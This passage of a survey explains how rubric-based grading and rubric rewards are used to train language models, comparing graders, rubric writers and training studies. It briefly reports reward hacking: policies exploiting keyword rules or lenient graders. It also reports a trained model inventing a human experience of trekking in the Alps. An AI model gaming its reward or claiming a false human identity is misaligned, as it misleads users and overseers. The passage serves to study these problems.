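A grader can agree with the panel and still be wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested the graders against medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks in each field, the panel's members reached a macro-F1 between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The experts marked different questions and replies from those in the table, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The expert results support ranking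 GPT-OSS-120B above GPT-4o-mini more than they support treating the panel as an authority. Each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, which reflects the models' similarity as well as their accuracy.

In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini graded the same set of professional work eight times, and its verdicts agreed across runs on 97.2% of the criteria. This figure measures consistency rather than accuracy, since the grader may make the same mistakes in every run.

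Small models can grade some kinds of work well. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) used a leading model to turn exams into rubrics and various models to grade the answers. The choice of grader accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and small models gave the same scores as the most expensive ones. Without the rubric, scores rose and the graders agreed less. Almost all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained. With an official answer, a grader mostly has to compare two texts, but with a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly", it has to decide what counts as clear. This may be why weak graders did so much worse in Mahmoud and colleagues' test.

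### Wrong in the same places

One way to correct a grader's mistakes is to take a majority vote among several graders. If three graders are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested how much the grading mistakes of ordinary language models overlap with those of decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The two kinds might fail on different items, because ordinary models can reason before they answer. The researchers used 5,003 human-marked pairs, each consisting of a piece of work and a criterion. The work included chemistry answers, chatbot replies and essays by language learners.

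One study took the 84 mistakes about which a decision model called Jev was most confident, all on criteria with graded scales. Three ordinary models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave 252 verdicts on the same items, and 96.0% of them repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the mistakes had been independent, about 50.3% would have. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the share was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the three companies also repeated most of the mistakes.

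Combining the graders therefore improved accuracy only slightly. When a decision model graded every item and passed the ones it was unsure about to one of the ordinary models, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader, even with the most favourable threshold for passing items on. Voting brought no clear gain. The combinations were useful mainly for saving money, because Jev cost far less than the language models.

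Some of these mistakes may stem from the human marks rather than the graders. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. The human marks may also follow conventions that the written criteria leave out. On the learners' essays, raters put 36.3% of the marks at the top two levels of the scale, while Jev and the three ordinary models put no more than 4.2% there. The top level for grammar described the writing as native-like, and the models may have applied this description more literally than the raters did. Rao and Callison-Burch could not separate this explanation from other possible causes, such as similar training data. The Decider matched the raters' accuracy on the essays, so the problem does not affect every model.

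Agreement between graders from different companies is therefore weaker evidence for oversight than it appears. Only human grades or checks against real-world evidence can expose a mistake that every member of a panel shares. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their own panel has this limit.

### Criteria written as code

In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) tried to take the language model out of marking altogether. They had a model translate each criterion into a short Python program once, then ran the programs on every reply. A program gives the same result each time, and a person can read it to see why a reply lost points.

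Code can also express rules that a weighted sum cannot. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can reward alternatives to penicillin and penalise recommending amoxicillin without a warning. For the man on warfarin, a program could set the whole score to zero if the reply tells him to stop taking it. It could also add up the paracetamol from the tablets and the cold powder, if someone had thought to include that check and the program could find the doses in the text.

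Dhole and colleagues tested whether the programs scored the better of two replies higher, which random guessing would do half the time. Three models wrote the programs, with and without extra text-processing tools, producing nine versions for each benchmark.

| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality (arguments) | HelpSteer (assistant replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria, marked by a Qwen3-30B-A3B model | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
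| Best of the nine sets of programs | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5, comparing the replies without a rubric | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The fastest programs took about 9 milliseconds per reply, 192 times faster than the Qwen model. They were also considerably better than that model on arguments and assistant replies. But these are the best results from nine versions, so they overstate how well a typical version does. On HealthBench, six of the nine did worse than the Qwen model, which was close to chance. The HealthBench test also replaced the physicians' criteria for each conversation with a handful of general ones.

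GPT-5.5's better results don't show that holistic grading beats rubrics, because GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model than the one that applied the criteria. A fair comparison would have the same model grade with and without the rubric.

Writing a rubric as code makes mistakes easier to find but does not prevent them. One program declared a maximum of 20 points although its parts added up to 19. A program that looks for words such as "bleeding" and "urgent" can miss a good warning that uses different words and accept a useless sentence that contains the expected ones. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model in training can also easily exploit such rules. Executable criteria suit things that a program can recognise reliably, such as a number, a format or a named drug. A reader still has to judge whether a warning is clear enough for a worried patient.

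### What human marking can and cannot teach

Teachers and psychologists faced these questions long before AI researchers did. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), Edward Thorndike found that when superiors rated army officers on separate qualities, such as intelligence and leadership, the ratings were more closely correlated than the qualities plausibly could be. He called this a halo, meaning that a general impression of someone influences the judgement of each quality. Similarly, a grader who likes a reply's calm tone might be too quick to accept that it names the signs of bleeding.

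Asking about each criterion separately is a common precaution against the halo effect, in which a grader's general impression of a reply influences its marks on individual criteria. This is easy to do with models, since a new request starts without any memory of the earlier marks. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, it cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as marking the whole rubric at once, and their main findings were the same either way. Mahmoud and colleagues found that it changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 percentage points. Either the halo effect is small for criteria with yes-or-no answers, or separate questions do not remove it, since the grader still reads the whole reply each time and can form the same general impression.

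In schools and universities, rubrics can make marking more reliable, according to *The use of scoring rubrics* (2007), Jonsson and Svingby's review of 75 studies. This is especially true of rubrics that are analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by example answers or training for the markers. The review did not find that using a rubric is enough to make a judgement valid. Markers can agree closely even when what they are judging matters little. Vague criteria remove even the gain in reliability. Dhole and colleagues note from earlier research that markers interpret such criteria differently or fall back on their overall impression. The essay results suggest that models also need examples and training, since the written levels alone did not show how the human raters used the scale.

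The strongest human evidence for separating individual judgements from the step that combines them comes from psychologist Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which compared expert predictions with simple weighted sums of the same information. The sums were "improper" because nobody had calculated the best weights. In one example, judges predicted graduate students' grades from about ten pieces of information. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while an equally weighted sum of the same information had a correlation of 0.60.

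Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at and recognising it, but bad at combining many different pieces of information. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, doctors examined biopsies, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but the features they had recorded did when combined by a statistical formula.

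A rubric divides the work in the same way, with the grader recognising features and the formula adding them up. Dawes's results support this division and suggest that the exact weights matter less than choosing the right criteria and knowing whether each one counts for or against a reply. Changing the weight on the ibuprofen warning from +5 to +4 would probably matter less than leaving that criterion out of the rubric.

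But Dawes could check the formulas against later outcomes, such as a student's grades or a patient's survival. Most rubrics have no such outcome to check against, only other people's or models' opinions of the same reply. Simple sums also work best when each feature is either always good or always bad, regardless of the other features. The two paracetamol doses don't meet this condition, because each is safe only if the man leaves out the other. And a model in training learns by trial and error which replies score well, whereas the students in Dawes's example had not written their applications that way.

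## Who writes the criteria, and how good are they?

The more a criterion spells out, the less the grader has to know and the more depends on whoever wrote the rubric.

### Making a criterion checkable

Suppose the rubric for the man on warfarin includes "explains the warning signs clearly". A grader might accept vague advice to see a doctor. Two narrower criteria would prevent this:

- names at least one of these signs of internal bleeding: black stools, blood in the urine, vomit that looks like coffee grounds;
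- tells the man to get urgent medical help if he notices one.

When developers have models write rubrics, they also ask for criteria that a grader can apply without already knowing the answer. The rubric-writing prompt in *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rejects the criterion "mentions the capital city of Canada" and recommends naming Ottawa instead. The prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) forbids abstract criteria that depend on the grader's own knowledge.

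Specific criteria have drawbacks too. A reply that gave a nosebleed that won't stop as its only reason to seek help would fail the first criterion above, even though the reason is valid. And if the criterion's writer gets a fact wrong, the policy earns points for repeating the mistake.

Criteria can come from a domain expert, a model that sees only the question, a model that also sees sample answers, or a procedure that adds criteria while the policy is in training. Experts are the usual standard, but they are slow and expensive. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) used expert rubrics with 33,554 criteria for only 1,864 science and mathematics problems, an average of 18 per problem. Training sets can be far larger, so developers have turned to models to write criteria.

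### Human and model criteria compared

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters who writes the criteria. They took 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, each with a human preference, and kept only pairs that were hard to judge. In many of these, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident.

Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their work into a short list of yes-or-no criteria. Models then picked the better answer in each pair under three conditions. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the human preference.

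| Grader | No rubric | Rubric by the same model | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

For most graders, replacing the model's rubric with the human one raised accuracy by about 27 points. The best grader reached about 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest gain was on safety. With one grading method, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25.3% of the safety pairs using its own rubrics and on 91.3% using human ones. The human rubrics stated when a model should refuse, and the models' rubrics often did not. Only about 80 of the pairs concerned safety, but the difference is too large to be chance.

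Across the five methods tested, the models recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, even though some methods produced about 15 criteria per request. Most of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion. Generating more rubrics for each request barely changed accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two human criteria per request, well above its score with a full rubric of its own.

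One request in the benchmark reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the reply to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours a reply that assumes 3% and calculates a figure over one that asks. Another request is for code that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The human-written rubric requires the reply to say that this is unrealistic, while the model-written rubric requires particular software libraries that the user never mentioned. In both cases, the model treated the request as answerable as written and listed what a complete answer would contain.

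The 27-point gap applies to pairs of answers that the researchers chose because they mislead graders, so it would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. The gap also measures agreement with human preferences, so if the annotators and the people who chose between the answers shared a mistaken belief, the human rubrics would score well because of it.

With human rubrics, graders still chose wrongly about 15% of the time. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to graders misapplying good criteria and partly to requests where preferences are ambiguous. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The grader noted that one answer lacked it, then chose that answer anyway for its better explanation. In another, both answers about drinking water met every criterion, so the grader made up another to break the tie.

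Making some criteria compulsory would have settled the coding case, and the rubric for the water question needed another criterion. Neither change would help where people disagree about which answer is better. The researchers did not measure how much each cause contributed to the 15%, so it is not an error rate for graders, who might be able to exceed 85%.

### Why the best answers matter most

A model writing criteria from the question alone must predict how answers will differ. Giving it sample answers helps, and *Chasing the Tail* explains why they should be good.

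Training usually aims for a high score while keeping the policy close to the model it started from. The ideal result of this compromise is

p′(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here p(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p′(y) is the probability after training, and r(y) is the answer's score. A smaller β lets training move the model further from its starting point. Training favours the highest-scoring answers heavily because the score is in the exponent.

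Suppose the starting model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. After training, about 63% of the policy's answers come from the top tenth of the starting model's answers, and less than 1% come from the bottom half. Misranking poor answers then does little harm, because the policy rarely gives them, but a rubric that can't distinguish an excellent answer from a merely great one affects most of what the policy writes.

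Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated that a score that ranks the best 10% of answers correctly but misgrades the rest can still lead to nearly ideal results. If the score reverses the order of the best answers, training improves the policy a little and then makes it much worse. The calculation assumes that the score depends only on an answer's true quality, so it leaves out tricks that raise an answer's score without changing its quality.

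Their method finds criteria for the top of the range by comparing strong answers:

1. A model writes a first rubric from the question.
2. A grader scores a pool of answers from other models with this rubric.
3. The rubric writer compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds or refines criteria to capture the difference between them.
4. The procedure repeats with the new rubric.

In a medical example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied under the first rubric. Comparing them produced a criterion requiring the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the two said so.

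To test the method, the researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on rubrics from different comparisons. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last row uses a wider set of strong models. The first two columns of results are for the medical training. The last two show how often GPT-4.1's preferred answer also had the higher rubric score, for pairs of stronger and weaker answers to 1,000 training questions. All figures are percentages.

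| Answers compared | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench | Agreement, stronger answers | Agreement, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 30.0 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 22.4 | 29.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One great pair | 26.5 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4 | 33.5 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 34.4 | 35.1 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

Comparing great answers mainly improved how well the rubrics ranked strong answers, as the theory suggests. The rubrics were still poor at this, and even the best agreed with GPT-4.1 on less than half of the stronger pairs, partly because the researchers counted ties as errors.

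GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the winners. The researchers used the same model for both so that a difference in taste between writer and judge could not affect the comparison. The wins therefore measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences, which may be wrong. HealthBench is a more independent test because physicians wrote its criteria, and the gain there was about five points.

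### RubricHub

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, used similar comparisons to build rubrics for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. Their procedure has three stages:

1. A model writes criteria after reading the question, a sample answer and a set of principles, such as that each criterion should test only one thing. The sample answer is there to keep the criteria relevant to what real answers contain.
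2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, do this separately. A model merges their lists, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.
3. A model compares two high-scoring answers and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might become a question about whether the code handles a particular edge case efficiently.

Medical and writing questions end up with more than 30 criteria on average. To measure what each stage contributed, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base separately on rubrics from each version of the procedure. Its HealthBench score was 60.9 with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote directly, 63.8 with the first stage, 65.0 with the first two and 66.2 with all three. On LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, the third stage made the largest difference, raising the score from 75.6 to 79.5.

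The untrained model had scored 22.8 on HealthBench, so the simplest rubrics already accounted for most of the improvement. The poor results of model-written rubrics in *RubricBench* don't contradict this, because the two studies test different things. A base model has a lot to learn, and it learns much of it from a plain list of what a medical reply should contain. *RubricBench* used pairs in which such a list is likely to mislead.

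Bad rubrics can still greatly reduce the benefit of rubric-based training. Li, Zhao and colleagues kept the medical questions from an earlier dataset but replaced its rubrics with their own. The model trained with the new rubrics scored 62.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.7 with the original ones.

Their best model scored 69.3, ahead of GPT-5 at 67.2. Before the reinforcement learning, it had learned to imitate GPT-5.1 answers that scored well on the rubrics, so the criteria explain only part of the result. The model was still far weaker than GPT-5 in general, scoring 58.5 to GPT-5's 85.7 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond.

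The final rubrics contain no penalties. Adding them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, a drop the researchers attribute to graders judging negative criteria inaccurately. Without penalties, though, the rubrics lack the most direct way to discourage a dangerous instruction, such as telling the man to stop taking warfarin.

### Adding criteria during training

Someone writing a rubric before training can't anticipate everything the policy will learn to do. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, whose rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Once every answer mentions limewater, the rubric doesn't distinguish a focused answer from one that adds irrelevant chemistry.

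The OnlineRubrics method writes new criteria at every training step. For each question, it samples eight answers from the current policy and eight from an earlier version. A second model receives these in pairs, along with the existing rubric, and writes weighted criteria for any important differences the rubric misses. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the original rubric and scores the answers with the combined list.

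Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage that missing criteria can do:

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ C × W

The left side is the difference between how a complete rubric would adjust the policy and how the actual rubric adjusts it. W is the total weight of the missing criteria, and C depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion reduces W, which tightens the bound. The result assumes that the existing criteria are right and that the grader applies them correctly.

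In tests with a seven-billion-parameter model, OnlineRubrics improved results by up to 8% over training on the original human-written rubrics alone. Human-written criteria and criteria drawn from comparisons during training seem to complement each other. *RubricBench* found that people are better at working out what a request needs, and the comparisons show what the policy is doing.

The limewater example also shows how this can go wrong. One answer wrongly states that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide (sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky), and the researchers describe this remark as a desirable feature that the rubric overlooks. A comparison could easily produce a criterion that rewards the mistake, because the prompt tells the second model to base its criteria on the answers and not on its own knowledge.

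DR Tulu, an open model released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, learned to write long research reports from rubrics that changed in a similar way. A model first searched the web and based the initial criteria on what it found. During training, it compared several of the policy's reports on the same question, then wrote positive criteria for useful features of some reports and negative criteria for the policy's bad habits. The procedure dropped criteria that every report passed or every report failed, since the policy could learn nothing from them. The searches can supply facts that neither the policy nor the rubric writer knows, which comparisons alone cannot do.

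### When graders prefer the imitation

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested whether model graders recognise expert writing. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements of about the same length. The same two models then graded the sections. In direct comparisons, they preferred the model-written section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. With a standard rubric generated for each section, the model-written version scored higher every time.

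The rubrics were at fault because they gave points for covering the paper's claims, methods and results. Models asked for an introduction tend to summarise the whole paper, so their introductions met many of these criteria. The experts lost points for details they had left out on purpose.

The proposed remedy uses the experts' text to correct the rubrics. A model starts with instructions for writing rubrics and finds where the resulting rubrics score a model-written section above the original. It then revises the instructions to make the originals score higher, and the process repeats. On papers not used in this process, the model-written sections at first scored 4.2 points higher than the originals on average. After five rounds, the originals scored 2.8 points higher. The revised rubrics gave more credit for selecting material and keeping to the purpose of the section.

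The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on these rubrics, updating the rubrics once to target the remaining faults. In a blind test on sections of their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. In a similar test on stories, the trained model won 19 to 1. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced in September that the team had "solved the AI slop problem", where "slop" means polished but poor AI writing.

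These 38 judgements are weak evidence for that. They show that training improved one model, but in the blind tests nobody compared its sections with the expert originals. On Wikipedia articles, training raised the rubric score only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where human writing scores 10 and GPT-5.6 scored 8.9.

The learned rubrics did not always favour experts either. On the second of the three rubrics for academic papers, eight of the ten models tested outscored the human originals. The researchers had developed that rubric against their own partly trained model, so it may have covered that model's faults but missed those of other models.

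The method also assumes that the expert's version is better. That is reasonable for a good paper today, but if a model learned to write better than the expert, the procedure would favor criteria that penalize the better writing. The researchers ask for criteria that reflect real quality instead of superficial signs of human authorship, but a higher score for the originals does not show which of these the rubric measures.

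### Models writing criteria for models

If the same kind of model writes the criteria, applies them and learns from the scores, a mistake it makes in all three roles can go unnoticed. For example, the *QUBRIC* prompt tells a model to compare a stronger and a weaker answer, and to treat content that appears in both as probably essential. If both answers contain the same misconception about warfarin, the misconception may become a requirement.

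Having several companies' models write the criteria helps only if the models make different mistakes. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, rubrics written by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 produced broadly similar scores on 200 training examples. A version revised by people was generally stricter, mainly because the revisers corrected criteria that were too lenient or too vague. The models' agreement therefore did not show that their criteria were strict enough.

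People can check a rubric more easily than a policy's answers, because the rubric is short and the policy may write millions of replies during training. They are likely to notice a wrong or vague criterion, but missing criteria are harder to spot. A reviewer with no medical training, for example, would have little reason to ask why a rubric does not mention St John's wort. Ought's graders similarly struggled to notice missing evidence.

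Breaking the circle requires information from outside the models, such as expert writing, documents or later results. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, get it from experts. They train a policy on a proxy reward until it starts to exploit the reward's errors, then stop, collect new expert feedback on a small number of outputs, update the reward and continue. The experts see the policy's latest behaviour, including habits nobody could have predicted when training began. But the method is meant for work that experts can judge well, given enough time. Where they cannot, their feedback may contain the same mistakes as the criteria it is supposed to correct.

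## What is gained by training models on rubric scores?

Developers accept imperfect criteria because rubrics let them use reinforcement learning on tasks that have no answer key. Studies since 2025 report clear gains, though in many of these studies another model did the final scoring.

### From rules to rubrics

Rubric rewards grew out of work on making chatbots safer. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." Each rater received one rule, tried to lead the chatbot into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. One model was trained to predict these judgements, and others were trained to predict which replies people preferred. Sparrow's training reward combined their predictions.

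When raters tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. Training on preferences alone had made violations more common, so judging each rule separately caught faults that overall preference judgments missed. But Sparrow was no better than earlier versions at resisting when raters pushed it to give medical advice, perhaps because it often found convincing search results to support that advice.

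*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, used a model to judge harm by applying a short list of principles written by people, so nobody had to label harmful replies. Developers could also change the principles without collecting new labels.

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) broke the rules down further, into true-or-false statements about a reply. If the chatbot should refuse a request, the best reply contains a short apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. Replies with judgemental language score lower, and those with disallowed content rank lowest. The researchers fitted a formula that turned these features into a safety score, which they combined with a separate reward for helpfulness.

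Rules like these apply to many conversations, so they can't include a warning about ibuprofen for one man on warfarin. Rubric-based reinforcement learning usually gives each prompt its own criteria. It extends a method that worked well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. Chen and colleagues describe research in which combining rubric rewards with rewards from program checks worked better than using either alone.

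### One round of training

A typical round has five steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A grader marks each answer against the prompt's rubric.
3. A formula combines the marks into one score per answer.
4. The training program compares each score with the group's average.
5. It adjusts the policy to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

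The most common version is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It gives each answer an advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the adjustment:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's score, m is the group's mean score and s is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose the policy writes four replies to the man on warfarin, and the grader scores them by the HealthBench rule. Their mean score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.31.

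| Reply | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about ibuprofen, names signs of bleeding, gives the maximum dose | 1.0 | +0.4 | +1.30 |
| Warns about ibuprofen, names signs of bleeding | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.65 |
| Warns about ibuprofen, gives the maximum dose, tells him to stop taking warfarin | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.97 |
| Only names signs of bleeding | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.97 |

Training penalizes the last two replies equally, although one is dangerous and the other is only incomplete. The penalty applies to the whole reply, so the third reply's good warning about ibuprofen becomes less likely along with its bad advice. Further rounds of training tend to correct this, because the warning also appears in replies that score well.

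The advantages depend only on score differences between replies in the group. If all four replies told the man to stop taking warfarin, each would lose 0.4 points, but the advantages would not change and the policy would learn nothing about the fault. Likewise, a grader that scores every reply too high by the same amount does not affect the advantages. But if it wrongly credited only the third reply with naming the signs of bleeding, that reply's advantage would rise from −0.97 to −0.29.

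Combining the scores for each criterion into one number also hides which criteria a reply met. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the ability they test and uses the groups to guide training. This raised scores on science questions by up to 7.43 points over the starting model. Another model graded the open-ended answers.

### The same grader with and without a rubric

Researchers can test whether the criteria themselves help by training one policy on a grader's overall ratings and another on the same grader's rubric scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) made this comparison using about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a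 small open model, which wrote 16 answers to each question for GPT-4o-mini to grade.

In one baseline, the grader rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and in another it rated the answer on the same scale by comparing it with the reference answer. Two other methods used the rubric. In explicit aggregation, the grader marked each criterion, and the score was a weighted sum of the marks. In implicit aggregation, the grader read all the criteria and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

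Implicit aggregation worked best overall. It improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond compared with ratings made without a rubric or reference. These are relative gains, so a rise from 30% to 32.1% would count as 7%. Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct.

A further experiment trained the policy on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards here used implicit aggregation.

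| Training reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Rating alone | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about eight points, and together they added 12. The rubric's benefit did not depend on a stronger model writing it. In a similar run, GPT-4o-mini wrote the criteria itself without reference answers, and the policy scored 32.7%. Gunjal and colleagues call even the weakest rubric method in the table significantly better than rating against a reference, but its lead of 0.3 points is too small to support that claim.

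GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, which weakens these results. It was one of the more lenient graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, so the policy may have learned partly to earn points that a better grader would not give. The gain on GPQA is smaller, but it can't come from a grader's leniency about explanations, because the questions are multiple choice and have an answer key.

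The success of implicit aggregation seems to conflict with Dawes's finding that people should let a formula combine the scores. However, the researchers had picked the formula's weights by hand, and they suggest that fixed sums can be brittle. Other results fit Dawes better, because the choice of criteria mattered more than the importance assigned to each one. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

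For oversight, the most important question is whether rubrics help weak graders. When a 7-billion-parameter model graded during training, the rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%, almost as high as with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. With a 14-billion-parameter grader, the rubric made almost no difference (24.9% and 25.0%).

### Checklists for everyday requests

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applied rubric-based training to 130,000 requests that people had made to chatbots. A 72-billion-parameter model read several answers of varying quality to each request and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. It then scored new answers on each item from 0 to 100. For items such as "contains the word 'dense'", a program also checked the answer.

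The researchers trained on pairs of answers instead of using the group comparison. They sampled two answers to each request and kept the 40% of pairs with the largest score difference on any single checklist item. They then trained the policy, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. In the table, "rating alone" means the same 72-billion-parameter grader without a checklist. Skywork is a separate reward model, trained to predict which of two answers people prefer.

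| Benchmark | Before training | Rating alone | Skywork | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, lenient checks | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| IFEval, strict checks | 72.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved every score, while the same grader's overall ratings made the policy slightly worse on all of them. An example that suggests why is the grader's scoring of two translations into Spanish, one correct and the other a jumble of several languages. It gave both 100 overall, but 95.2 and 0 with the checklist. The programs accounted for part of the checklist's lead, but the policy still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them.

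Programs check the answers on IFEval, which tests exact instructions such as a word limit. The checklist's gain there was 2.3 points with lenient checks and only 0.1 with strict ones. Models do most of the judging on the other benchmarks, so the larger gains are less certain. Skywork did much better than the checklist on AlpacaEval, which uses more general requests. The title is therefore too broad, since checklists were better for detailed instructions but not for everything.

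The criteria had to be written carefully. When the model wrote checklists from the request alone, the IFEval score with lenient checks fell to 74.3, slightly below its starting point. Grading also took a lot of compute, about four days on eight high-end chips, because the grader scored each item 25 times.

### Models learn the style that the rubric rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train for qualities that are harder to define, such as empathy and a natural writing style. They collected more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, models or both, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples. Their scoring rules went beyond a weighted sum. For instance, failing a critical criterion could cancel all other points.

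The model's average score rose from 65.29 to 70.50 on seven benchmarks, which mostly test writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored 68.08. Models grade most of the writing, so these gains partly reflect what model judges prefer. The researchers compared their model only with its untrained version and with DeepSeek-V3, so it is unclear whether a different reward would have worked as well on the same data.

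However, scores fell on some tests with definite answers: GPQA Diamond from 63.00 to 60.35, a programming benchmark from 63.77 to 59.43, and IFEval from 83.55 to 81.70. Scores on two mathematics competitions rose. In a separate test, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found that the model improved on several open-ended benchmarks but got worse at following exact instructions.

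Huang and colleagues call this trade-off a seesaw. When they trained only on creativity and empathy, their model's IFEval score fell by 5.9 points, and when they trained only on following instructions, its score on a measure of emotional intelligence fell by 2.2. They reduced the conflict by training for instructions first and creativity second.

One rubric rewards a plain, human voice and penalises anything that sounds like AI. A user asked the model when it had felt most alive. The original model replied that it had no such experiences and offered to help the user think about the question, while the trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, including its numb fingers. This was an improvement by the rubric's standards, but Sparrow's rules had forbidden that chatbot to claim feelings or a human identity.

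### What human experts thought of the results

The best human evidence comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, in which Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta to write research plans. Carrying out each plan to test it would have taken far too long, so they took grading criteria from published papers. A model extracted a research goal, a reference plan and a rubric from each paper, and a second model cut the rubric to ten criteria. The machine-learning part of the training set had 6,872 goals.

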